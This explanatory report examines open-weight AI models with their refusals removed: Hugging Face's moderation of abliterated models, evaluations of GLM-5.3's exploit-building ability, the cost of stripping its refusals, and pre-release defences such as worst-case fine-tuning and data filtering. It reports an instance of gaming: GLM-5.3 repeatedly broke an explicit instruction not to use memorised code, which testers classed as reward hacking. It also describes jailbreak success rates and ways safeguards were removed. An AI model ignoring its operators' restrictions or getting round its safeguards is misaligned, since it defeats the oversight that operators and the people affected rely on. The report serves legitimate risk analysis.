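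Hugging Face relies heavily on its users to find violations. According to *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, the company doesn't screen out uncensored models in advance and steps in only after a report. Reporting a repository opens a public discussion, where the person reporting it gives a reason, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*.

In July 2026, Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). This is lower than 10a Labs' total for March, but it covers only models with those tags, so the number hadn't necessarily fallen.

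In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of Z.ai's large open-weight model GLM-5.3 that was described in its name as "abliterated for offensive cyber". A second abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same creator was still available in November, but users had to accept conditions before downloading it. The creator said this one refused 7.5% of harmful requests. Other accounts were still offering models explicitly for offensive hacking. One advertised that its GLM-5.3 version had produced working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what someone types).

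Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's question about why it had removed one such model and left others. It may have received a report about only that model. Or it may have judged the model by its name, in which case an uploader could easily get round the rule by giving the same weights a blander name.

A rule based on behaviour would be harder to evade but also harder to write. Someone would have to test thousands of models, and a ban on those that rarely refuse would catch some unmodified models, such as Mistral Large 2. Base models don't refuse in the ordinary sense, and researchers and companies need them as starting points. Hugging Face could instead ban models whose refusals were deliberately removed. That would cover the abliterated models and leave the official ones alone, but it would also remove models that novelists and security researchers use legitimately.

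### Why copies outlast the original

Taking down a model has little effect on copies that other people have made. A compressed copy contains a complete set of weights, so it still works after the original model's page disappears. Huihui-ai's 192 original models had about 1,800 compressed copies under other accounts, which would still be available if Hugging Face deleted only the originals.

Hugging Face also can't delete many of the copies, because they are in Ollama's registry or on the disks of people who have already downloaded them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that 33% of the uncensored models it identified had spread to five other hosting platforms. Even if every copy were deleted, the developer's own weights would still be public, and someone could use Heretic to remove the refusals again.

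Hugging Face would remove more models by acting against the accounts that make compressed copies than by acting against those that publish the originals. Hundreds of accounts publish originals, and 61% of them have published only one, so each takedown achieves little. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. The largest made 36%, using a partly automated process that accepts requests from the public.

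One of the three accounts disappeared from Hugging Face with its models some time after 10a Labs had collected the data, removing 936 copies, 11% of the total. 10a Labs says that further copies of these survive elsewhere but doesn't say how many, so it's unclear how much harder the models became to find. Other accounts could also take over the work, since quantising a model is routine and software does most of it.

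Old copies become less useful as newer models surpass them, and someone has to make and publish a refusal-removed version of each new model. A hosting site that acted quickly could therefore delay the spread of each new version, though the delay might be short with Heretic available.

### The dispute over hosting

People who work on security or abliteration disagree about whether Hugging Face should carry these models. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November 2026 that anyone, whatever their intentions, can now get a model with no guardrails that is nearly as capable as the best closed models. He later called abliterated models "certainly problematic". CrowdStrike sells protection against attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the warning. His claim about capability applies only to the largest open-weight models, and the typical model in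 10a Labs' survey is far less capable than frontier models.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, conceded that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but said that offering the finished product to everyone is different. The GitHub data give this some support. If many programmers use whichever model they can fetch with one command, then making refusal-removed models less convenient to get should reduce casual use, even if many copies remain available. It would do much less to stop someone willing to spend an afternoon looking for one.

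Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, regards refusals as censorship. He says abliteration "turns a model into an answering machine" and doesn't make it a weapon. This is a fair description of the chatbots that make up the largest group of applications, but, like Hartford's distinction between knowing and doing, it fits agents less well. It also doesn't address Woodward's point, which is about who gets the model rather than what its maker intended.

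Andrew Arditi, lead author of the 2024 paper on the refusal direction, told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn". The paper defends publishing the method on the grounds that people could already remove refusals. That argument works fairly well for hosting small models, which anyone with a decent graphics card can now edit at home. It works less well for the largest models, such as GLM-5.3, which need several times as much hardware at 16 bits as at 4 bits. One of the refusal-removed versions still on Hugging Face in November was in 4-bit format, so anyone who downloaded it could skip the edit and rent a much smaller machine.

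## GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed: a test near the frontier

Most of the evidence on agents with their refusals removed comes from small or old models. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai launched in August 2026, is large and recent. The US government's AI testing centre called it the most capable open-weight model yet for hacking. Within days of its release, people published copies with the refusals removed. Anthropic then removed the refusals itself and tested the modified model. Other testers have examined the original model, and their scores differ widely from Anthropic's, largely because they counted different things.

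### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but kept the weights private for another two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it needed time to test and strengthen the safeguards. Meanwhile, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reported that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

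The new model has the same base as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, so all of the improvement came from later training. Axios reported that Z.ai had the model practise hacking tasks to make it better at finding flaws. But in the GLM-5.3 model card, Z.ai calls the hacking ability "emergent" and writes that it "developed faster than we expected". The largest gains were in exploiting flaws, which means writing code that uses a flaw to make a program do what the attacker wants. Both accounts can be true, because practice at finding flaws may have improved the model's ability to exploit them more than Z.ai had planned.

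At launch, Z.ai reported scores for GLM-5.3 that were close to those of the best closed models. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well a model finds known flaws, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real flaws into working exploits, it scored 54.4%, more than double GLM-5.2's score but below those of two closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

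It is also a strong general agent. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that it scored 88.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. Qwen 3.8 27B, which fits on one graphics card, scored 73.0%, according to its developer. The gap is wider on the programming test DeepSWE, where GLM-5.3 scored 66.9% and Qwen scored 42.2%.

Z.ai and its partners, including two universities and several Chinese security companies, also used the model on real software and reported 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 projects. Axios writes that Z.ai rated more than 1,000 of them as critical or high severity, but *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* describes more than 1,000 as medium to high, which is a much weaker claim.

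Z.ai said it had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor GLM-5.3's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the refusals come with the downloaded weights. Two more weeks of work could strengthen the refusals and give the partners time to find flaws, but it couldn't extend the other protections to copies run elsewhere. Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement that it would have no control over how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

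It then released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's policy of requiring organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. According to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), modified copies of GLM-5.3 were online within days.

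### How many exploits it built

A month after the release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) published Anthropic's own tests of the model in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. The paper's main claim is that models of this kind "have now arrived" in public hands.

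ExploitBench required the models to build complete exploits for known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. According to Vonk's summary of the study, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%). If the attempts were independent, chance alone could produce a difference of four or five points, so the test doesn't show that either model is better. Repeated attempts at the same flaw aren't fully independent, which makes the uncertainty larger.

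The second test had 100 tasks based on open-source programs. A success meant taking full control of which instructions the program runs next. GLM-5.3 did this in 4% of the tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Anthropic took the rise from zero as a sign that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold. Four successes are weak evidence for this, though they are consistent with the larger test.

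Anthropic's researchers also worked with the models directly. One had GLM-5.3 work for a day on a local copy of a popular browser, which took less than an hour of the researcher's own time. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maker. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working series of exploits after eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention. At Z.ai's prices, the session would have cost $20.40.

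The browser session suggests that even a benchmark score of 12% may be enough for an attacker, who needs only one working exploit and can discard the failures, provided the attempts are cheap and run on a private copy of the target. However, an experienced security researcher chose the target in that session, so the result doesn't show what someone without such experience would get from the same model.

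### What it cost to remove the refusals

GLM-5.3 refuses when someone asks it outright to attack a critical system. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Each figure comes from 50 trials, according to Vonk, so the true rates could be somewhat different:

| Change to the model | Trials in which it complied | Range consistent with 50 trials |
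|---|---|---|
| None, first method | 64% | 50% to 76% |
| None, second method | 92% | 81% to 97% |
| Abliteration | 100% | 93% to 100% |

The last two ranges overlap, so abliteration may have made the model only slightly more compliant than the better of the two methods that did not change the weights. Abliteration's practical advantage is that the change is permanent.

Fasano and colleagues also report that the attacks failed on Claude models with their safeguards on. By Vonk's account, however, Anthropic could try only the first method on Claude, because the others need a kind of access that it doesn't give its customers. The result therefore reflects both Claude's resistance to the first method and Anthropic's control of the model, which ruled out the others.

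The edit took about 2,200 GPU-hours and cost roughly $4,400. The model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests before the edit and between 2% and 12% after it. The creator of the abliterated copy on Hugging Face reports a similar refusal rate, 7.5%, on a different set of requests.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues put the cost of editing a 70-billion-parameter model at less than $5. GLM-5.3 is about ten times as large, so size alone can't explain a bill nearly 900 times higher. Much of the difference was probably trial and error, since Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need only about 600 chip-hours, or $1,200. Sixteen data-centre chips could do that in a day and a half, which is consistent with how quickly modified copies appeared.

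GLM-5.3's scores on science questions didn't drop after the edit. Most of the four smaller reasoning models that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested got worse at graduate-level science after a cruder edit. The GLM-5.3 result suggests that a careful edit can preserve a large reasoning model's knowledge.

### The missing exploit score for the edited model

The study's two main results appear to concern different versions of the model. Vonk reports compliance, refusal rates and science scores for the edited GLM-5.3, but attributes no exploit to it. The exploit counts are for GLM-5.3, with no mention of the edit. Anthropic probably measured exploit ability on the original model and removed the refusals in a separate experiment. If so, the claim that GLM-5.3 can hack as well without its refusals as with them is an inference.

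Science questions are a poor check on this inference, though it is a reasonable one. In Young's tests, one edit of Gemma 4 31B looked harmless on the measure used to select it but lowered the model's score on a coding test by 53 points. Small losses of reliability also matter most in tasks with many dependent steps, such as building an exploit. One seller of a modified GLM-5.3 advertised that it had written working ransomware, but that is a seller's claim rather than a measured result.

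Running ExploitBench on both the original and the edited model would test the inference directly, but even 410 attempts with each would give only a rough answer. If the original succeeded in 12% of attempts, the edited model's rate would have to fall to about 8% before the difference clearly exceeded chance, so a loss of a quarter of its successful exploits could go undetected.

The question matters less if people can get the original model to do the same work. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits as an agent. The security company Irregular had a similar result in October when it tested the official release of GLM-5.3, which refused none of the 13 attack scenarios.

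Building an exploit in a test environment looks much like ordinary security work, so models trained to help security researchers are likely to accept it. The refusals that Anthropic removed apply more to openly criminal requests. Abliteration may therefore do little to help an attacker who can describe each job as research. It helps more when an agent works alone for hours, because the agent may come across signs of what it is really doing, and a single refusal could end the task.

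### Why ExploitBench gives 12%, 54% and 61%

On 17 September, twelve days before Anthropic's study, CAISI published its own assessment of GLM-5.3. It called the model "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but put it about four months behind the best US models on a combined measure, as Vonk reports. Vonk also gives CAISI's scores on two benchmarks, and these are very different from Anthropic's scores.

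| Tester | Test and scoring | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ExploitBench, complete exploits per attempt | 12.2% | 13.7% (Mythos Preview) |
| Z.ai | ExploitBench, launch score | 54.4% | Behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| CAISI | ExploitBench, best of three attempts, partial credit | 61.1% | 100% (best US score) |
| CAISI | ExploitGym, best of three attempts, partial credit | 9.4% | 44.4% (best US score) |
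| Anthropic | 100 tasks on open-source programs, full control | 4% | 6% (Mythos Preview) |

Taking the best of several attempts raises a score considerably. If a model succeeds in 12.2% of attempts and every flaw is equally hard, its chance of at least one success in three is:

1 − (1 − 0.122)³ ≈ 0.32

In practice some flaws are much easier than others, so the same ones tend to fall each time and the real gain is smaller.

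Partial credit raises the score further. On ExploitBench, a model passes a series of milestones on the way to a complete exploit. CAISI's later assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, listed the number of tasks on which each model reached each milestone. Suppose there were five milestones of equal value and a model always reached the third. It would score 60% with partial credit and 0% if only complete exploits counted. GLM-5.3's 61.1% and 12.2% are therefore compatible, and the model seems to get partway often but finish much less often. Z.ai's 54.4% is close to CAISI's score, so Z.ai probably gave partial credit too.

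The gap looks small in Anthropic's study and large in CAISI's partly because they compared GLM-5.3 with different models. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, from April, while CAISI used the best US models it had tested by September, and closed models had improved in between. Measured in months, the gap is nearly the same in both studies. GLM-5.3, from August, roughly matched Mythos Preview on Anthropic's tests, which puts it about four months behind.

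Scores of 9.4% and 44.4% are compatible with a lag of four months, because the lag measures only how long ago the best closed model had the same ability, and ability can grow a lot in a short time when progress is fast. AISI said the closed models of April 2026 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing.

In both studies the testers switched off the US models' safeguards. Vonk concludes that the comparison mostly shows who has access to a version without restrictions. The scores measure what the models can do, but most customers of the closed models can't use all of that ability. For them, the practical gap between GLM-5.3 and a closed model may be smaller than in CAISI's figures, or even reversed.

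### Long attacks on simulated networks

An attacker breaking into an organisation has to get a foothold, find passwords, move from machine to machine and reach the data, and each step depends on the last. AISI tested GLM-5.2 on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs and could process up to 100 million tokens per run.

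GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. On short hacking tasks, where the model had five attempts at each of 70 problems, the lag was four months. The longer lag might mean that open-weight models are worse at sustaining a plan than at separate hacking skills. AISI was cautious about this explanation because it had few simulated networks to test on and couldn't tell whether a model had stalled for lack of hacking skill or for lack of persistence.

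The open-weight models were cheaper to run. A full-length run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, $85 with either Claude model, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which made less progress than the other three. These figures are based on the developers' list prices, but AISI didn't use the developers' services for the open-weight models, so its actual costs may have differed. A low price per run partly makes up for a low success rate, because an attacker can afford more attempts.

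GLM-5.3 has completed some long attacks in testing. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Irregular's tests of the model on scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on each other and recover when something failed. It completed 3 of the 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, it used a compromised application to reach internal services, found other routes through the network and coordinated work on several machines. It also wrote and repaired its own scripts.

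Succeeding "at least once" shows that the model can complete such an attack, but the standard is generous because a single lucky run gets the same credit as succeeding every time. GLM-5.3 also left ten scenarios unfinished, and AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that it still trails the leading models. Irregular first saw this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3.

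The two sets of results can't show how much GLM-5.3 improved on its predecessor at long attacks, because AISI and Irregular used different networks and scoring. AISI's simulations also had no defenders watching the network and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, a failed attempt may alert someone, so an attacker who needs ten tries may not get them. Retrying is much safer for an attacker working on browser exploits like those in Anthropic's tests, because they can be developed in private.

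### Memorised code and broken instructions

Irregular also found a reason to doubt some of the scores for finding flaws. In a separate test, its researchers planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had used code it memorized in training. A model that has memorized the original program can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, without working out why the new code is dangerous.

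Remembering the code helps much less with an unknown flaw in real software, because the remembered version already contains the flaw. Memory could inflate scores on tests such as CyberGym, which use known flaws, if the model has seen the corrected code. Irregular saw closed models rely on memory too, so comparisons between models may be more reliable than the scores themselves. Memory can't explain how GLM-5.3 found new browser flaws for Anthropic's researcher.

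Irregular explicitly told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and reached the right answer that way. Pogorelec reports that the researchers classed this as reward hacking, or getting the expected result by breaking a rule the task was meant to test. They advised operators to check whether the model follows restrictions before giving it more access. This advice matters more for a copy with its refusals removed that runs on private hardware, where instructions may be the only restriction left. An owner who tells such an agent to stay inside a test network has little reason to assume it will.

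### How many months behind

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag in hacking ability range from four to seven months. One estimate in the table comes from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI), which combines scores from several hacking tests into one index.

| Model | Estimate by | Kind of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
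| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking tests | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, in September | Combined measure | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Index of hacking tests | 6 to 7 months |

The third row follows from the release dates. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. In the same assessment, its general ability matched that of GPT-5.2, released in December, a lag of six months. At least in these tests, the model was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability.

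The estimates for GLM-5.3 are harder to reconcile. Barry's index puts it six or seven months behind the frontier. That corresponds to early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed, so the index appears to rank GLM-5.3 below Mythos Preview, which it nearly matched in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic tested only a few kinds of exploit, which might suit GLM-5.3, and an index built from many tests is less sensitive to such strengths. Such an index can also include weaker or older tests that don't separate the best models well. The evidence supports a lag of roughly half a year or a little less, but nothing more precise.

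Sources agree more that the gap is narrowing. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and the gap was smaller by the time it tested GLM-5.2. It warned that this didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that closed models made in April 2026. GLM-5.3 seems to have repeated much of it. Z.ai had claimed that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, and Japan's AI Safety Institute reported the same on 30 October, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) on the news site 日本時事新聞.

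### Anthropic's interest in the result

Anthropic sells access to closed models, and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Vonk points out that the study ends with a call for governments to test the model's successors, and that this "can be genuine concern and convenient at the same time". OpenAI has a similar interest and responded sooner. Its president, Greg Brockman, published a warning about open-weight models with advanced hacking skills on 17 August, three days after Z.ai's announcement.

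Anthropic's conflict of interest is a good reason to check its results against those of others, and its main finding about the model's ability holds up. CAISI, Irregular and the Japanese institute all found GLM-5.3 unusually strong for an open-weight model. Z.ai, which also has a commercial interest, made even larger claims about it. Of this group, only Anthropic has published a cost for removing the refusals, although the modified copies on Hugging Face show that outsiders could do it.

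Anthropic's interest shows more in its wording. Fasano and colleagues describe the model as released "without meaningful safeguards", and Vonk notes that they leave out Z.ai's two-week delay. GLM-5.3 did have safeguards, since it refused more than nine in ten clearly harmful requests before the edit. They were meaningful against a user who would ask once and give up, but gave little protection against anyone willing to try the simplest techniques.

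The study also acknowledges that defenders can use the model. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after the safeguards on US models blocked its requests for help, Axios reports. A closed model's refusals and filters can hinder people trying to repair the damage, because many of their questions are ones an attacker would also ask.

### The hardware needed

GLM-5.3 is too large to run on a laptop, with weights that fill 141 files. Vonk says the obstacle for an attacker has shrunk from an access programme for vetted defenders to "a rental bill". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the model's size as 320 billion parameters, but eWeek gives 700 billion for the base it shares with GLM-5.2. The larger figure is more likely, because it is close to the 744 billion usually quoted for GLM-5.2.

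Anthropic's costs work out to $2 per hour for each chip. At that price, the sixteen chips needed to run the model at full precision would cost $32 an hour to rent, or about $770 a day. A 4-bit copy needs four chips, which would cost $8 an hour, or about $190 a day. Either is out of reach for a teenager with a gaming computer, but trivial for a criminal group that expects a ransom. The lower figure assumes that the model still builds exploits well at 4 bits, which none of these tests measured.

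The same rented chips can run more than one agent, because a single loaded copy of the model can process requests from many agents together. Each agent's transcript takes up memory, which limits how many can share a copy. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model that has already built a working exploit for Chrome, could lower the cost further.

### Lambert's reply about real attacks

In October 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert answered such warnings by pointing out that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Its weights had then been public for five to nine weeks. If the model had made major attacks easy for many people, some evidence might have surfaced by then.

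In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Axios mentioned the attack in its report on Z.ai's announcement but didn't name the model used. The attack came before the GLM-5.3 weights were public, so the attackers can't have been running a downloaded copy, and the attack isn't evidence against Lambert. But it shows that people were already using similar agents against real targets.

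However, the lack of a public case is weak evidence of safety, because investigators would often be unable to identify the model. No vendor keeps a record of what the model does on rented or private hardware. Investigators see the exploit and the traffic on the victim's network, but these may not show which model wrote the code, or whether a model wrote it at all. They might find out by seizing the attacker's machine or recovering prompts or scripts left behind.

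Lambert's observation is therefore most useful against claims of an immediate wave of attacks, because such a wave should produce other signs, such as a sharp rise in successful break-ins, even if nobody could identify the model. It is much weaker evidence against a smaller number of attackers using GLM-5.3 to work faster, because the public record of attacks would look nearly the same with or without a few such groups. The tests can't show whether these groups exist either, because they measure what the model can do in a laboratory.

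## What developers can do before releasing weights: gpt-oss, filtered data and harder-to-remove refusals

A developer can't recall a model's weights once they are public, so it has to deal with misuse before the release. It can test how dangerous the model would become if someone modified it, and keep the weights private if the danger is too great. It can leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that a modified model is less useful for causing harm. It can also try to train refusals that survive abliteration and fine-tuning.

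### OpenAI's worst-case versions of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the open-weight reasoning models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, its researchers built harmful versions of the larger model to see what a capable attacker could do with it. Developers had usually judged this risk by how often a model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that refusal rates measure only the released version, which an attacker can change.

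The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could train an existing model further but couldn't build one like gpt-oss. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and scores on a test of graduate-level science held up. They then trained two versions that OpenAI did not release, one on biology with a web browser and another on hacking with a browser and a command line.

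The researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, then one of OpenAI's best closed models, which OpenAI had judged to be below "High" in its framework for dangerous abilities. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. For the biology tests, the researchers also compared gpt-oss with unmodified versions of leading open-weight models.

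| Test | Modified gpt-oss and o3 | Modified gpt-oss and open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical biology knowledge that is hard to look up | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
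| Outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio | About level | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | Not compared |

Much of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and training the model to use the browser. The released model scored zero on the long answers because it refused to give them. After the extra training, the model was still worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols.

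Removing refusals did not improve the model's hacking scores, because the original model had never refused the test tasks. Training on 264 hacking challenges raised its score on the professional set slightly, by an amount that could be chance. Even after training, the model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches, which are general weaknesses in an agent. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set, probably too many for an attack on a live network to go unnoticed.

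OpenAI considered two questions in deciding whether to release gpt-oss, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The first was whether attackers could fine-tune the model to High ability in biology and chemistry or in hacking. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that they couldn't. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the release might add a small biological risk.

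Comparing gpt-oss with unmodified rivals makes this conclusion safer, because fine-tuning them too would probably have raised their scores and made gpt-oss look like a smaller addition. But the small training sets and simple harness may have made gpt-oss look less dangerous than it was, since a determined attacker might have got more out of the model. The comparison with o3 may also have understated the danger. A month before the release, OpenAI had decided to treat another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so a model about level with o3 may have been only a little below that threshold.

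### The same comparison in December 2026

Closed models are now far more capable than o3. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the "Critical" level for hacking. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Better closed models don't make gpt-oss more dangerous, so they don't undermine OpenAI's 2025 decision to release it. If anything, the marginal risk from gpt-oss has fallen, because an attacker can now download GLM-5.3 instead. The result OpenAI's researchers got from fine-tuning gpt-oss is no longer a reliable upper limit, because someone fine-tuning it today would have better harnesses and stronger models to learn from, though they would do better to start from a newer model.

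The study is a much weaker argument for releasing other models. Training gpt-oss to hack achieved little because the model was a poor agent. The best open-weight models are no longer poor agents, and GLM-5.3, for example, got better at hacking partly through practice. A developer can't assume that malicious fine-tuning would do as little for such a model as it did for gpt-oss.

A comparison with existing open-weight models also gets easier to pass each time someone releases a better one. If each new model scores three points above the previous best, no single release looks like a significant advance, but ten releases raise the score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues saw this problem and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. For hacking, it has become harder to show that the absolute risk is low than that the marginal risk is.

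Few developers have published tests like OpenAI's. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) reviewed models released up to 2025 and knew of no other leading open-weight model with a reported test of adversarial fine-tuning before release. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 to work on its safeguards, but Anthropic's test of the model without its refusals came too late to affect the release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says developers should treat worst-case tests as necessary before release.

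### Training a model without the dangerous text

A bad test result gives a developer a reason to hold the weights back, but it doesn't make the model safer. One way to make it safer is to keep it from learning dangerous material. OpenAI tried a mild version of this with gpt-oss, roughly halving the amount of text from several biology datasets. It then compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability and no such reduction. With refusals removed from both, gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict, so the reduction seems to have had little effect.

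In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered much more thoroughly. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on the full data and some on filtered data. Their filter first searched each document for terms connected with biological threats, and about 92% of the documents in the main dataset passed. A small language model could then review the rest and keep the harmless ones. The strictest version dropped every flagged document without review. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train a model.

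To measure the effect of filtering, the researchers used multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer got 46% right on the standard test, compared with 25% for guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, where the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general tests showed no apparent loss.

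The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods. One of those methods, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of harmful material. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon undid this protection but had no effect on the filtered models.

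This kind of protection doesn't depend on refusals, so abliteration doesn't remove it. OpenAI's weak result is consistent with these findings, because half the documents about a subject may still contain each important fact many times. The comparison with o4-mini also involved two separately developed models, which could have hidden a small effect.

The 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. At the $2 per chip-hour that Anthropic's costs for GLM-5.3 imply, that is about $68:

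- 2 chips × 17 hours = 34 chip-hours
- 34 chip-hours × $2 = $68

An attacker could easily afford to keep training for much longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to get than computing time. The biology dataset they used and the related datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would take more expertise to assemble. They didn't measure how much text an attacker would need, or how good it would have to be.

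The experiment also used small models that had no chat training and knew much less than current models. Larger models might learn a subject from the few relevant documents that a filter misses. Stricter filtering could prevent this but would also remove more useful text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) explores filtering tokens instead of whole documents, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents.

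### An agent that can look things up

Models trained on filtered data lack the knowledge that was removed, but they can still use it when it appears in the prompt. This limit matters especially for agents. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract.

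An agent with a search tool can put such text into its prompt by opening a web page. The vendor of a hosted service could filter the search results or stop the task. Nobody has to do either on a private machine, and the developer of the weights can't remove the papers from the internet.

Circuit breaking stopped the models from using the abstracts, including when it was combined with filtering. But every defence failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts, which someone running an agent at home can also do.

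O'Brien and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that a model that searches for information adds little for a person who could search for it themselves. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a long task in which an agent reads dozens of papers, compares them and works out what to do next, because few novices could do that alone.

The test may also exaggerate how easily an agent would recover the missing knowledge. Each abstract contained the answer to its question, whereas a real agent has to know what to search for and recognise a bad source. Human experts search their own fields better than novices do. Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models, but they know of no direct test on large ones. A fair test would give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same search tool and the same long task. If the filtered model did much worse, filtering would still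 be very useful, even for agents.

Filtering looks less promising as a way to limit hacking ability. Attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and a model without it would probably be worse at ordinary programming, which is a large part of what customers pay for. Models can also gain hacking ability after pretraining. GLM-5.3's improvement on its predecessor came entirely from later training, so filtering the base model's data wouldn't have been enough to prevent it.

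Filtering also doesn't seem to produce lasting refusals. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out. These models didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suspect that filtering can keep a model from learning precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not from becoming generally willing to be offensive or help with harmful requests.

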